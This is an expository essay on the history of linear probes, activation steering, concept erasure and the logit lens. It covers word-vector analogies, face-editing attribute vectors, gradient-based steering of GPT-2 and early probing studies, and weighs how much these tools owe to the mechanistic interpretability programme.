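# Where linear probes, activation steering, concept erasure and the logit lens came from, and what they owe to reverse-engineering neural networks

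## The four tools, the reverse-engineering programme, and how to test a claim of credit

Linear probes, activation steering, concept erasure and the logit lens are four methods for reading or changing the numbers that a neural network computes between input and output. Researchers use linear probes to find out what information about a text a language model holds, activation steering to push its answers one way or another, concept erasure to remove information such as a person's gender, and the logit lens to watch a prediction form layer by layer. All four are often listed among the achievements of mechanistic interpretability, the effort to reverse-engineer neural networks by recovering the algorithms they have learned in a form that a person can follow. It is harder to tell whether the tools needed that effort in order to exist, because the name has changed its meaning since Chris Olah,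 then at OpenAI, introduced it in 2020, and because "credit" can refer to inventing a tool, improving it or getting people to use it.

### Activations, layers and directions

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using weights set during training, and outputs a new list. The list a layer outputs for a given input is called an activation. It is a vector, which can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the list.

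Today's language models are mostly transformers, which handle text as a row of tokens (words or pieces of words). Elhage, Nanda and colleagues gave the now-standard description of the design in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). The model first turns each token into a vector, its embedding. Every layer then adds its output to that vector instead of replacing it, and the running total at each token position is the residual stream. At the end, an unembedding matrix turns the total into a score for every token that might come next. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Elhage and colleagues preferred the name "residual stream" to the usual "embedding", and they traced the design to older networks from Jürgen Schmidhuber's group.

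In a made-up example, a model with two layers and a three-dimensional stream reads "The soup was superb and I left feeling". At the last position the embedding is (1, 0, 2). The first layer adds (1, 1, 0), which makes (2, 1, 2), and the second adds (0, 2, −1), which makes (2, 3, 1). When "vile" replaces "superb", the final activation is (−1, −1, 1). The two final activations differ by (3, 4, 0), which is (0.6, 0.8, 0) when scaled to length one. This is a direction, meaning a vector in activation space along which some concept varies, in this case the diner's mood. An activation's dot product with the direction measures how far along it the activation lies, which is 3.6 for the superb soup and −1.4 for the vile one. With a real model, researchers average over many examples of each kind before they subtract, and call the result the difference in means.

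The toy model is enough to show what each tool does.

- A linear probe is a linear classifier that researchers train on activations to test whether these encode a given property. Here it could learn the weights (0.6, 0.8, 0) and label every activation that scores above 1 as a pleased diner.
- A steering vector is a vector that researchers add to the activations while the model runs, in order to change its output. Adding (3, 4, 0) to the final activation for the vile soup gives (2, 3, 1), and the model's next word is then the one it would have produced for the superb soup.
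- Concept erasure edits activations so that a classifier can no longer recover a given property from them. Subtract from each final activation its component along the direction, and both come out as (−0.16, 0.12, 1), which leaves nothing to tell the two diners apart.
- The logit lens applies the unembedding matrix to activations from the middle of the network, to show what the model would predict at that point. If the score for "happy" is the sum of the first two coordinates and the score for "sad" is twice the third, then "sad" leads by 4 to 3 after the first layer of the superb-soup run, and "happy" leads by 5 to 2 after the second.

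Nobody had to ask how the second layer computed (0, 2, −1), which is the kind of question the reverse-engineering programme exists to answer.

### Reading algorithms off the weights

The founding text of the reverse-engineering programme was *Zoom In*, published in March 2020. In it, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues asked what picture of a network would emerge if people spent thousands of hours tracing every neuron and its connections. They mainly studied InceptionV1, an image classifier with around 10,000 neurons. According to Distill, the online journal that opened a series of articles with the essay, a group could study that many neurons one by one.

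The essay makes three claims, which it presents as speculative. The first is that features are the basic units of a neural network and correspond to directions, which may be single neurons or combinations of neurons in a layer. The second is that weights connect features into circuits, subgraphs that carry out an identifiable computation, often with fewer than a dozen features. The third is that similar features and circuits form in different models trained on different tasks.

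The main example was curve detectors, neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1 that respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels. They come in families whose members respond to different orientations. Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that these neurons detect curves. Four concern what makes the neurons fire: images optimised to excite them, photographs from the dataset, synthetic curves, and rotated versions of the same picture. The other three concern the weights. A curve detector takes its input partly from simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer, through a five-by-five grid of weights in which the positive weights trace out a curve. Simple detectors with a similar orientation excite the neuron, and those with the opposite orientation inhibit it. The neurons that use its output detect things like circles and spirals. Finally, when the researchers set all the weights by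 hand according to this account, the resulting neurons behaved much like the originals. Olah and colleagues proposed testing this kind of understanding by whether it lets someone predict what an edit to a circuit's weights will do.

Olah and colleagues also reported the main obstacle, which is that some neurons respond to several unrelated things. One fired for cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They called these neurons polysemantic and suspected that many result from superposition, in which a network spreads a feature over many neurons, presumably to fit in more features than it has neurons.

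Olah and colleagues wrote in the essay that others had already suggested claims along the lines of their first and third, but they did not say this about their claim on circuits. So the programme's founders did not claim to have originated the idea that networks represent meaningful features as directions. Probes, steering and erasure all rely on that idea.

Olah and several collaborators then moved to the AI company Anthropic and began studying language models. Elhage and colleagues defined mechanistic interpretability as an attempt to reverse-engineer the detailed computations of transformers, much as a programmer might turn a compiled program back into readable source code. They began with transformers that had at most two layers and only attention, the part that moves information between token positions. There they found induction heads, which let a model continue a repeated pattern.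 Given the sequence ABABA, some attention heads locate an earlier A and others, working with them, attend to the token that came after it, so the model predicts B.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), Olah developed the analogy with software. A network's weights correspond to the compiled program, its activations to the contents of memory, and a neuron or a direction to a variable. Olah thought finding meaningful directions was arguably the central task of reverse-engineering, but an engineer who knows what every variable stands for still has to work out what the program does with them. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), Bereska and Gavves describe the full aim as specifying a network's computation completely, perhaps as explicitly as pseudocode.

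They contrast this bottom-up work with a top-down approach, which starts from a human concept and looks for where and how activations encode it. The top-down approach includes auxiliary classifiers such as probes, and representation engineering, its best-known programme. A top-down researcher with the soup model would collect pleased and displeased reviews, find the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0), check that it works on new reviews, and perhaps use it to steer. A reverse-engineer would want to know which weights in the second layer turned the word "superb" into (0, 2, −1), and how later parts of a larger network used the result. The methods can overlap, since a reverse-engineer may well train a probe to find a variable, and a top-down researcher may intervene on activations to check that a direction has some effect. But only the reverse-engineer's work is meant to end in an account of the computation.

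### How one name came to cover both

Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, distinguish four meanings of "mechanistic" in interpretability research. The last column below shows how each meaning applies to a linear probe.

| Meaning | What it takes in | Does a linear probe count? |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Research that finds causal mechanisms inside a network | Not by itself, since a probe shows only a correlation |
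| Broad technical | Any research that describes a model's internals | Yes |
| Narrow cultural | Any research from the mechanistic interpretability community | It depends who trained it |
| Broad cultural | Any research on the interpretability of AI, above all of language models | Yes |

Some researchers would define "mechanistic" even more strictly than the narrow technical sense does, reserving it for a complete causal path from input to output. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that this would exclude most of the programme's early work. Induction heads, for example, would not qualify because they account for only part of that path. The narrow cultural sense is odd because it describes the people rather than the method.

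The cultural senses grew out of two communities that worked in parallel for years with little contact. By Saphra and Wiegreffe's account, researchers in natural language processing were publishing focused studies of linguistic structure in neural models as early as 2016. They held a first workshop, BlackboxNLP, in 2018, and the field's main conference gave interpretability its own track in 2020. Their methods included probing, attention maps, and the analysis of single neurons and of the geometry of representations. In computer vision, interpretability mostly meant saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that mattered most to a classification. Olah recalled in 2024 that a senior colleague at Google Brain, put off by saliency maps, had dismissed all interpretability as worthless. Olah wanted a term that would persuade such sceptics to reconsider. "Mechanistic" therefore began as a contrast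 with saliency maps, not with probing, which few people in computer vision were doing under that name.

The contrast stopped being useful when the programme moved to language models in 2021, because an established community there already had similar aims. The newcomers largely failed to engage with it. Many came from outside language research, and some from outside machine learning. They were drawn by the argument that language models might threaten human survival and that understanding the models better could reduce the danger. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their findings on blogs, forums and chat servers, and many researchers in the older community did not know the new one was growing there. Popular guides for beginners often started their reading lists with work from 2021 or 2022.

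Saphra and Wiegreffe document a resulting case of misplaced credit involving activation patching, which replaces an activation from one run with that from another to measure its causal effect. In *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* (2022), Nanda attributed the technique to a 2022 paper on editing facts in language models, although two groups had applied it to neural networks in 2020. His guide, which was popular with newcomers, classed the technique as mechanistic but not the paper. Saphra and Wiegreffe have a stake in this dispute because their own early papers belong to the older community, but anyone can check the publication dates they rely on. They also credit the newer community with making the field popular, and say that the discovery of induction heads went beyond earlier work, which had described predictable attention heads one at a time. The field's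 popularity brought grants and students, which gave researchers in the older tradition a reason to adopt the "mechanistic" label for what they were already doing.

The definition of mechanistic interpretability also widened. *What did “scheming” and “mech interp” mean pre-2023?*, a note for people new to AI safety, compares the old definitions with a recent one. In November 2022, researchers at Redwood Research, a safety laboratory, described reverse engineering a model's computation into components that humans can understand, and Nanda and colleagues used much the same words in January 2023. Google DeepMind's interpretability team published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025, when it gave up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. That paper has a far wider definition, which covers any use of a model's internals (its weights and activations) to understand or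 explain its behaviour.

The team deliberately widened the definition, arguing that many people in the community were already working on things broader than reverse-engineering. It gave the example of the sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. The team considered its approximations much too rough to count as reverse-engineering, and said that in any case it concerns representations rather than mechanisms.

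Taken literally, even the 2025 definition excludes some uses of the four tools. It covers a probe that helps explain why a model behaves as it does, but not a probe that flags misuse or a steering vector used only for control, because in those cases nobody is using the internals to understand anything. The DeepMind team recognised this and extended its own remit to include such work.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) uses "mechanistic interpretability" broadly enough to include earlier and parallel work on language and vision. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) treat both reverse engineering and concept-based probes as parts of the field. Olah, who coined the name, remarked in 2024 that it had become an umbrella term. The original aim continues under the name "ambitious" mechanistic interpretability, and *An Ambitious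 Vision for Interpretability* defends this attempt to fully understand how neural networks work. One commenter on the note for newcomers found it perverse to apply the term to linear probes that have nothing to do with mechanisms.

In its widest usage, "mechanistic interpretability" includes linear probes by definition, regardless of who built them or when, so including them doesn't show what reverse-engineering contributed. The claim worth testing is about the narrower reverse-engineering programme, the effort to recover a network's algorithms from its parts, which Olah began in 2018 and named in 2020.

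### What would count as evidence of a debt

Counterfactual credit is the share of a result, or of its early arrival, that would have been missing without a given programme. It can differ for a tool's origin, refinement and adoption. Suppose a linguist trains the first probe in 2016, a reverse-engineer discovers in 2023 that it works better at a different point in the network, and a company deploys it in 2025 because its engineers took a course that reverse-engineers taught. The programme then has no share in the origin, a real share in the refinement, and possibly most of the credit for that company's adoption. The 2025 deployment is therefore not proof that the programme invented the probe, nor is the 2016 paper proof that the programme contributed nothing.

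Dates are the easiest evidence to check. Olah first tried to explain neurons through their weights in 2018, presented the ideas in a keynote talk in 2019, and published the essay in March 2020. A tool with a clear precedent before 2018 cannot owe its origin to the programme, and one with a precedent from 2018 or 2019 is unlikely to. But later users may have reinvented the tool without knowing of the precedent, so the version that spread could still be the programme's own. Precedents are also a matter of degree, since almost any tool has a forerunner if it is described loosely enough.

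When two groups independently reach the same method at about the same time, the method would probably have arrived without either one. The sociologist Robert Merton made the classic case for this in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), arguing that discoveries become virtually inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators have turned to the problem. He could point to a list of some 150 independent discoveries and inventions that William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas had compiled in 1922. *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes a stronger version of his claim from 1961, that all discoveries are in principle multiple and those made only once need special explanation.

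Later measurements give the idea qualified support. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, searched more than 40 million journal articles for papers that independently displaced the same earlier reference in later citations. They found that breakthroughs tend to come as multiple discoveries, as Merton argued, though not in the statistical pattern he expected. However, two papers can displace the same reference without making the same discovery. Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, is more doubtful. He objects that famous cases show only that independent discovery can happen. A survey of 1,947 academics in 1966 implies that a rival beats researchers to their result in about 2.5 per cent of projects, and a study of protein structures from 1999 to 2017 found 2.9 per cent. If the chance that somebody else will publish a given idea is 2 to 3 per cent a year, the chance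 that nobody will within twenty years is 54 to 67 per cent. Clancy adds that the rate seems to be higher for ideas already known to be important, and that the true rate of rediscovery is hard to observe because once a result is public, others who could have found it stop looking.

So a well-documented double discovery is strong evidence that a tool did not depend on one programme, provided the two groups had not both absorbed the same ideas from the reverse-engineers. The lack of a second discoverer is weak evidence that the tool did depend on the programme.

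Papers usually state their aims and cite the work they built on, and both are evidence of influence. A method whose inventors cite word vectors and fairness research, but nothing on circuits, probably did not come from circuits research. But researchers also cite work they never used, out of courtesy, and the history of the two communities shows that they leave out work they should have known. Stated motives can be tidier than the real ones, especially when someone supplies them years later, as Olah did for the word "mechanistic".

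A more technical test is to ask what a person must know to run the method. Nobody needs to know a circuit to train a probe or subtract two averages. The logit lens requires more knowledge of the architecture, since it relies on layers that add to a common stream, but that is part of the transformer's design, not a finding about what any trained model has learned. A method that requires a circuit as its input clearly owes a debt to the reverse-engineering programme, but the programme might also have prompted someone to try a method that doesn't, or given them reason to expect that it would work.

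Some debts are for software, training or funding, and the reverse-engineering community has offered a good deal of all three. The ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme, for example, has brought many newcomers into interpretability from outside machine learning since 2021. Such help mainly affects how tools are refined and adopted, and it is hard to know what would have replaced it. A student who learned to steer models on a safety grant might otherwise have learned it in a university language group, or might never have worked on neural networks, and a paper's acknowledgements don't show which.

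## 2013–2019: Vector arithmetic in word embeddings and image generators

Probes, steering and erasure all treat a concept as a direction in activation space. That idea became famous in 2013 through word embeddings, which are vectors that a small network learns for each word from the words that appear near it in text. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) presented two such networks, built at Google. One predicts a word from its neighbours, and the other, called skip-gram, predicts the neighbours from the word. Both omit the hidden layer that made earlier language models slow, so they could learn good vectors from 1.6 billion words in less than a day.

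### King minus man plus woman

Mikolov, Wen-tau Yih and Geoffrey Zweig had reported in another 2013 paper that subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector whose nearest word is "queen". If this holds generally, then "woman" minus "man" is a direction for gender, and adding it to "king" changes the gender but keeps the royalty.

To measure how often the arithmetic works, Mikolov and colleagues wrote 19,544 questions of the form "a is to a′ as b is to what?", for example "big is to biggest as small is to what?". The answer is the word x whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the point that the arithmetic reaches:

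x = argmax cos(x, a′ − a + b), where cos(v, w) = (v · w) / (‖v‖ ‖w‖)

Only the exact word counts as correct, so synonyms are marked wrong. With a vocabulary of 82,000 words, guessing would score close to zero. Skip-gram vectors scored 55 per cent on questions about meaning (capitals, currencies, family members) and 59 per cent on questions about grammar. An older recurrent language model, which had taken eight weeks to train on the same text, scored 9 and 36 per cent.

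The search skips the three words in the question, a rule that Mikolov and colleagues mention in a parenthesis. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, put the three words back and found that the nearest word was b itself in 93 per cent of cases and a′ in another 5 per cent. Without the rule, then, the answer to king minus man plus woman is usually "king". A made-up space with two dimensions shows how this happens. Let "man" be (1, 2), "woman" (1, 3), "king" (9, 2) and "queen" (8, 4). The arithmetic gives (9, 3), whose cosine with "king" is 0.995 and with "queen" 0.990. The offset from "man" to "woman" is so small that the result stays closest to "king", and the search returns "queen" only because it skips "king".

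Linzen also tried ignoring the offset and reversing it. Returning the nearest neighbour of b solved 70 per cent of the questions about plurals, presumably because "bananas" is already close to "banana", and subtracting the offset instead of adding it still solved 45 per cent. Reversing a question should not affect accuracy if the offset accounts for the answers, but it reduced accuracy on American cities and their states from 69 to 17 per cent. The published scores therefore overstate how much the offset contributes, though it does help. With the same vectors, the full method scored 60 per cent overall, against about 24 per cent for the nearest neighbour of b.

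Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar agreed in *Analogies minus analogy test* (2020) that the standard test is flawed, but they still found regularities in several popular embeddings. They distinguished an offset between whole classes, which points from capitals to countries even when the pairs are mismatched (London with France, Ottawa with China), from an offset that connects each capital to its own country. *Discovering linguistic (ir)regularities in word embeddings through max-margin separating hyperplanes* (2020) drops the assumption that offsets are parallel. It assumes only that a flat boundary can separate the two kinds of word, and it recovers regularities even when the offsets look quite different from one another. Subtracting one class average from another needs only the offset between classes, and a linear probe needs only the flat boundary. Analogies therefore require more regularity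 than most of the later tools do, so Linzen's criticism weakens the case for those tools less than the case for analogies. Researchers also put the arithmetic to practical use, and in 2016 they began removing gender from word vectors.

### From words to faces

In November 2015, Radford, Metz and Chintala (2015) showed in *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks* that vector arithmetic also worked for images. They trained pairs of networks in which a generator turns random numbers into an image and a discriminator learns to tell generated images from real ones. They wanted to make this training stable and show that the results were useful. Citing the "king" example, they tested whether the generator's input vectors had a similar structure. Arithmetic on the vectors of single faces gave unstable results, but when they averaged the vectors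 of three faces for each concept, the generated faces changed as intended. They also found that the direction a face is looking varied linearly.

In the same paper they tried to stop a generator of bedroom images from drawing windows. They drew boxes around 52 windows in 150 generated images and fitted a logistic regression to predict from the activations in one layer whether a location was on a window. Then they switched off the 200 feature maps to which the regression had given positive weights. The network mostly drew other objects where the windows had been. This was a forerunner of both probing and erasure, because it fitted a linear classifier to hidden activations and then intervened on what the classifier had found. It was cruder than later methods, since it removed whole feature maps instead of a direction.

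A generator of this kind works only from random numbers, so nobody could use it to edit an existing photograph. A month later, Larsen, Sønderby and colleagues (2015), in *Autoencoding beyond pixels using a learned similarity metric*, got round this by adding an encoder. Their model was partly a variational autoencoder, in which one network compresses an image into a latent vector z and another, the decoder, rebuilds the image from it. They trained it on CelebA, a set of 202,599 photographs of faces, without using the labels that come with the set. Afterwards they used the labels, which mark 40 attributes such as eyeglasses or a fringe, to compute what they called visual attribute vectors:

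v = (mean of z over faces with the attribute) − (mean of z over faces without it)

z′ = z + αv

The decoder then turns z′ into a picture of the same person with the attribute. The number α sets the strength of the change, and a negative α removes the attribute. This method is called difference in means, and researchers still use its formula almost unchanged to steer language models.

The papers by Radford and colleagues and by Larsen and colleagues appeared a month apart, and both drew on Mikolov's analogies. Larsen and colleagues named word vectors as their inspiration and also cited Radford and colleagues, so the two papers were not independent discoveries.

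### The smile vector and its gender

Larsen and colleagues warned that their method would have trouble with attributes that tend to occur together, such as heavy makeup and lipstick. Tom White's *Sampling Generative Networks* (2016) describes the same problem in his online service, which added smiles to people's photographs or removed them using a difference in means that he called the smile vector. When the service removed a smile, it also made the face more masculine.

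The cause lay in the photographs. In CelebA, 31 per cent of all faces are smiling women and 27 per cent are unsmiling women, while 17 per cent are smiling men and 25 per cent unsmiling men. Men therefore make up 35 per cent of the smiling faces and 48 per cent of the others. Suppose, as a simplification, that a smile adds a vector S to the latent vector, being male adds a vector M, and everything else averages out. Then

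v = (S + 0.35M) − 0.48M = S − 0.13M

Subtracting v takes away the smile and adds a little of M, which is what users of the service saw.

White solved this by duplicating photographs until the data were balanced across both attributes. The share of men is then the same among smiling and unsmiling faces, so M cancels out. He used the same method to separate smiling from having an open mouth, though the two occur together in most real photographs.

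Balancing can only correct for attributes that somebody has labelled. White also made a vector to sharpen blurred pictures, but it brightened them too, apparently because the people who labelled CelebA were more likely to call dark pictures blurry. CelebA had no label for brightness, so he couldn't balance for it. He removed the side effect by blurring a large set of images, encoding the originals and the blurred copies, and subtracting one mean from the other. Each image appeared in both sets, so the sets differed only in blur.

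White also used the smile vector to detect smiles, scoring each face by the dot product of its latent vector with the smile vector. Over all 40 attributes, these classifiers averaged 86 per cent accuracy with one generative model and 84 per cent with another, close to the 87 per cent of the best purpose-built system in his comparison. Accuracy can overstate performance on rare attributes, since a classifier that always outputs "not bald" is nearly always right. Even so, White showed in 2016 that the same vector could be used both to detect an attribute and to change it.

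The method spread quickly. *Deep Feature Consistent Variational Autoencoder* (2016), published the month after White's paper, computed a vector for eyeglasses from 1,000 faces with them and 1,000 without. *Reconstructing Faces from fMRI Patterns using Deep Generative Neural Networks* (2018) used a smile vector in brain research. *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias* (2019) replaced the averages with a linear classifier and used the direction perpendicular to its decision boundary to edit images. The classifier was in effect a probe, and its weights gave the editing vector. These faces also came from CelebA, and the researchers balanced them for smiling and gender before fitting the classifier.

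### Editing the activations of an ordinary classifier

All these vectors came from image generators whose training encouraged a tidy latent space. In *Deep Feature Interpolation for Image Content Changes*, Upchurch, Gardner and colleagues (2016) instead used VGG-19, a standard network that other researchers had trained to classify photographs. They reasoned that because a classifier ends in a simple linear layer, its earlier layers must have arranged images so that a flat boundary can separate the categories. If a flat boundary separates faces with beards from faces without, then moving along a single straight line should add a beard.

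To change a photograph, they first collected 100 similar faces with the desired attribute and 100 without it. They ran these through VGG-19, recorded the activations at three layers, and subtracted the mean for faces without the attribute from the mean for faces with it to get a vector w. They then added w, scaled by a factor α, to the photograph's activations φ(x). VGG-19 does not generate images, so they used gradient descent to adjust an image's pixels until its activations matched the edited ones. This took 20 seconds for a small picture and five minutes for a large one.

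Upchurch and colleagues compared their edits with those from Larsen and colleagues' model. They showed 136 online workers pairs of edited faces and asked which face better expressed the attribute while preserving the person's identity. The workers preferred the edits made with VGG-19 by 12 to 1. The ratio was 38 to 1 for adding glasses and 4.6 to 1 for making someone look older. All the faces in this comparison were men's, because the dataset had too few women.

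The method needed aligned faces, because a moustache that appears in a different place in every picture averages out to nothing. With too many comparison faces, the average could mix left-facing and right-facing people and produce a nose with two tips. The method could not rotate an object, and it did poorly at filling in the missing half of a picture. Upchurch and colleagues also warned that if the faces with the attribute were older on average, the vector would age people as well, the same problem White had.

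They said they were very surprised that a network trained only to classify images had a space as good for editing them as one trained to generate them. For the history of steering, this is the most telling result of the period, because it suggested that usable directions arise in ordinary networks and can be found by subtraction. However, they used VGG-19's activations only as a space for defining the edit. They didn't change the network's behavior, and its classifications played no part.

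### Directions without labels

Gabriel Goh's blog post *Decoding The Thought Vector* started with directions and looked for the concept each one represented, the reverse of the earlier work. The post is undated, but later citations place it in 2016, and a short notice linking to it, Crealectics' *Decoding the Thought Vector* (2017), shows that it was online by October 2017.

Goh started from White's smile vector. If some directions have meanings, he reasoned, perhaps the whole latent vector is nothing but a sum of a few meaningful directions, which he called atoms:

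x ≈ y₁d₁ + y₂d₂ + … + yₙdₙ, with most of the y's equal to zero

If the atoms d were all at right angles, the dot product of x with an atom would give the amount of that atom in x, but a space of 100 dimensions would have room for only 100 atoms. When each vector uses only a few atoms, the space can hold many more than 100, and a suitable algorithm can still recover them. Goh discussed this as sparse superposition. To find the atoms, he used K-SVD, an existing algorithm that looks for a dictionary of atoms from which each vector in a collection can be rebuilt using only a few.

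On a face model trained on CelebA, the dictionary had atoms for head angle, facial hair, lighting, expression and face shape, although nobody had specified these features in advance. Adding an atom to a picture changed the corresponding feature. Goh then applied the algorithm to a photo-captioning system and used the atoms to find out why some captions were wrong. One caption left out some Lego figures. The system's vector did represent them, using the atom for skateboarders, but the part that writes sentences had failed to combine that atom with the one for a keyboard. Other findings stayed unexplained. For example, Goh wrote that he did not understand why one atom turned aeroplanes into knives.

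Goh called his method a way of reverse engineering the data structure inside the vector. In terms of Olah's later comparison of neural networks with software, it recovered the variables but not the program. Goh ended by asking how the decoder works and whether one could read the dictionary directly from it, which is close to the question that circuits researchers took up.

Goh later co-wrote *Zoom In*, so the research on vector arithmetic and the reverse-engineering programme had at least one person in common. Anthropic's *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) cites both his post and *Zoom In* as earlier work, according to a reader's notes titled *Notes from the original paper*. One shared author doesn't show how much of *Zoom In*'s first claim, that features are directions, came from the smile vector. But the vector arithmetic came first, so any influence at this stage ran from it to the reverse-engineering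 programme.

### Steering a language model by gradient

Text was harder to control than faces, because a language model produces one token at a time and has no single latent vector that holds the whole passage. In *Plug and Play Language Models* (December 2019), Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues changed a model's activations as it generated text, to control the topic or tone without the expense of retraining the model. The team, mostly from Uber's AI laboratory, adapted a 2017 image-generation method that one member, Jason Yosinski, had helped develop.

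They combined the 345-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a language model, with a small attribute model that estimates how likely a text is to have a given attribute. By Bayes' rule, p(x | a) ∝ p(x) p(a | x), so the probability of a text x given an attribute a is proportional to the language model's probability for x times the attribute model's probability for a given x. The attribute model can be a list of words on a topic or a single-layer classifier that reads the average of the language model's activations. That classifier is a linear probe with about 1,000 parameters per attribute.

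When a transformer generates text, it keeps a cache of vectors called keys and values for every earlier token, and all that it uses from the earlier text reaches the next prediction through this cache. Call the cache H and the change to it ΔH. For every new token, the method runs the model forwards and lets the attribute model score the result. It then works backwards to find the gradient, the small change to the cache that would raise the score fastest, and takes a step that way:

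ΔH ← ΔH + α g / ‖g‖^γ, where g = ∇ log p(a | H + ΔH)

After 3 to 10 such steps, the method runs the model on the altered cache, draws the next token and repeats the process. Used alone, this procedure soon produces nonsense that satisfies the attribute model. Dathathri and colleagues therefore added a penalty for moving far from the original model's predictions, and blended the altered predictions with the original ones.

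Human raters judged 11.1 per cent of GPT-2's unaltered samples to be on the target topic. Drawing several samples and keeping the best raised this to 15.8 per cent, while altering the cache alone raised it to 46.9 per cent. Doing both gave 51.7 per cent, about level with CTRL, a 1.6-billion-parameter model trained specifically for such control. Fluency ratings fell slightly, from 3.60 to 3.52 on a five-point scale. Altering the cache also made related words that were not on the topic list more likely. For example, a text steered towards science mentioned philosophers before it reached the first listed word, "laws".

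Sentiment was harder to control. Altering the cache alone doubled the share of samples with the right sentiment, from 19.3 to 39.6 per cent, but lowered fluency from 3.54 to 2.79. Choosing the best of several unaltered samples also roughly doubled the share, and the two methods together raised it to 73.7 per cent. With a classifier for toxic language and the gradient reversed, the method cut toxic output from 63.6 to 4.6 per cent on adversarial prompts designed to provoke it. On three ordinary prompts, each the name of an ethnic or religious group, toxicity fell from 10 to 6 per cent on the first and from 12 to 4 per cent on the second, but rose from 8 to 10 per cent on the third.

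Dathathri and colleagues related their work to research on controlled generation, translation and the transfer of writing style. They already described attribute models that "steer" text, and they mentioned that Subramani and colleagues had that same year steered a language model into reproducing arbitrary sentences.

### What was still missing in 2019

By the end of 2019, three months before *Zoom In*, researchers had published nearly every part of what people now call activation steering, but no single method combined them.

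| Work | Where the change comes from | What it alters | What produces the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larsen and colleagues; White | A difference in means, computed once | The latent vector of an image generator | The decoder, running as usual |
| Upchurch and colleagues | A difference in means, from faces similar to the photograph | Hidden layers of a pretrained classifier | A search for matching pixels |
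| Dathathri and colleagues | Gradients, computed afresh for every token | The cached keys and values of a pretrained language model | The language model, running on the altered cache |

Researchers did not arrive at steering a language model with a fixed vector, computed once and then reused, until 2022 and 2023. This would have taken less computation than the gradient method, which needs several backward passes for every token, but in 2019 there was little reason to be confident that it would work. A gradient adapts to each sentence, so its success did not imply that one vector would have the same effect on a language model in every context, as the smile vector had on different faces.

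## 2015–2022: Linear probes in language and vision research

White used his smile vector both to add smiles and to detect them, whereas a linear probe only detects. At least half a dozen groups had published work on linear probes by 2018, when Olah first tried to explain neurons through their weights.

### Fitting a probe

The procedure has five steps.

1. Freeze the network's weights, so that training the probe cannot change the network.
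2. Run the network on labelled inputs. For each one, record the activation h at a chosen layer and a label y, which is 1 if the input has the property and 0 if not.
3. Find the weights w and the number b for which p = sigmoid(w·h + b) comes closest to the labels. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−z), turns any number z into a probability.
4. Measure the probe's accuracy on inputs left out of the fit, and compare it with the accuracy of always guessing the commoner label.
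5. Repeat at the other layers.

Suppose a language model has two-dimensional activations, and the property is whether a sentence has a plural subject. Two training sentences with plural subjects have activations (3, 1) and (4, 2), and two with singular subjects have (0, 4) and (1, 5). With w = (1, −1) and b = 1, w·h + b is 3 for both plural sentences, so p = 0.95, and −3 for both singular ones, so p = 0.05. The probe is then tested on four new sentences. For the two with plural subjects, at (2, 2) and (1, 3), p is 0.73 and 0.27. For the two with singular subjects, at (0, 3) and (1, 4), p is 0.12. If p above 0.5 counts as plural, the probe gets three of the four right, while random guessing would get two on average.

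The difference in means for the training sentences is (3, −3), which points the same way as w. In real data the two directions usually differ, because the fit also depends on how activations vary within each class.

### From word vectors to whole networks

Researchers first used probes to study word vectors. *The Expressive Power of Word Embeddings* (2013), which came out in the same month as Mikolov's skip-gram paper, used classifiers to find out what four published sets of vectors captured. In *What's in an Embedding?* (September 2015), Köhn trained linear classifiers on six kinds of word vector in seven languages to predict properties such as a word's part of speech, case, gender and tense from its vector alone.

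Köhn wanted "to evaluate embeddings on a variety of languages", since most evaluations covered only English and relied on analogies or similarity ratings. He chose a linear classifier because it divides the space into one convex region per class, so high accuracy means that the members of a class lie together. The classifier predicted part of speech from skip-gram vectors with 94.4 per cent accuracy. An earlier group had clustered the same kind of vector first and reached at most 85.8 per cent. Köhn suspected that the clustering had discarded information.

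In 2016 several groups moved on to vectors for whole sentences. In *Does String-Based Neural MT Learn Source Syntax?*, Shi, Padhi and Knight (2016) tested whether translation models learn grammar without being taught it. They trained a logistic regression to predict whether an English sentence was active or passive from the vector a model had computed for it. The regression was right about 93 per cent of the time for a model that translated into French, but only about 83 per cent for a model that copied the English, which was no better than always answering "active".

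In *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks* (2016), Adi, Kermany and colleagues aimed to take "a first step towards opening the black box" of sentence vectors. They used 200,000 Wikipedia sentences to test whether a classifier could recover a sentence's length, the words it contains and the order of two of them from its vector. The classifier had a hidden layer, so it was not a linear probe. Vectors from a recurrent network, which reads one word at a time, gave 82 to 87 per cent accuracy on length, given enough dimensions. Averages of word vectors gave 45 to 65 per cent, compared with 20 per cent from guessing. This surprised the researchers because an average does not include the number of words. They traced the result to the magnitude of the averaged vector, which shrinks as more words partly cancel one another out.

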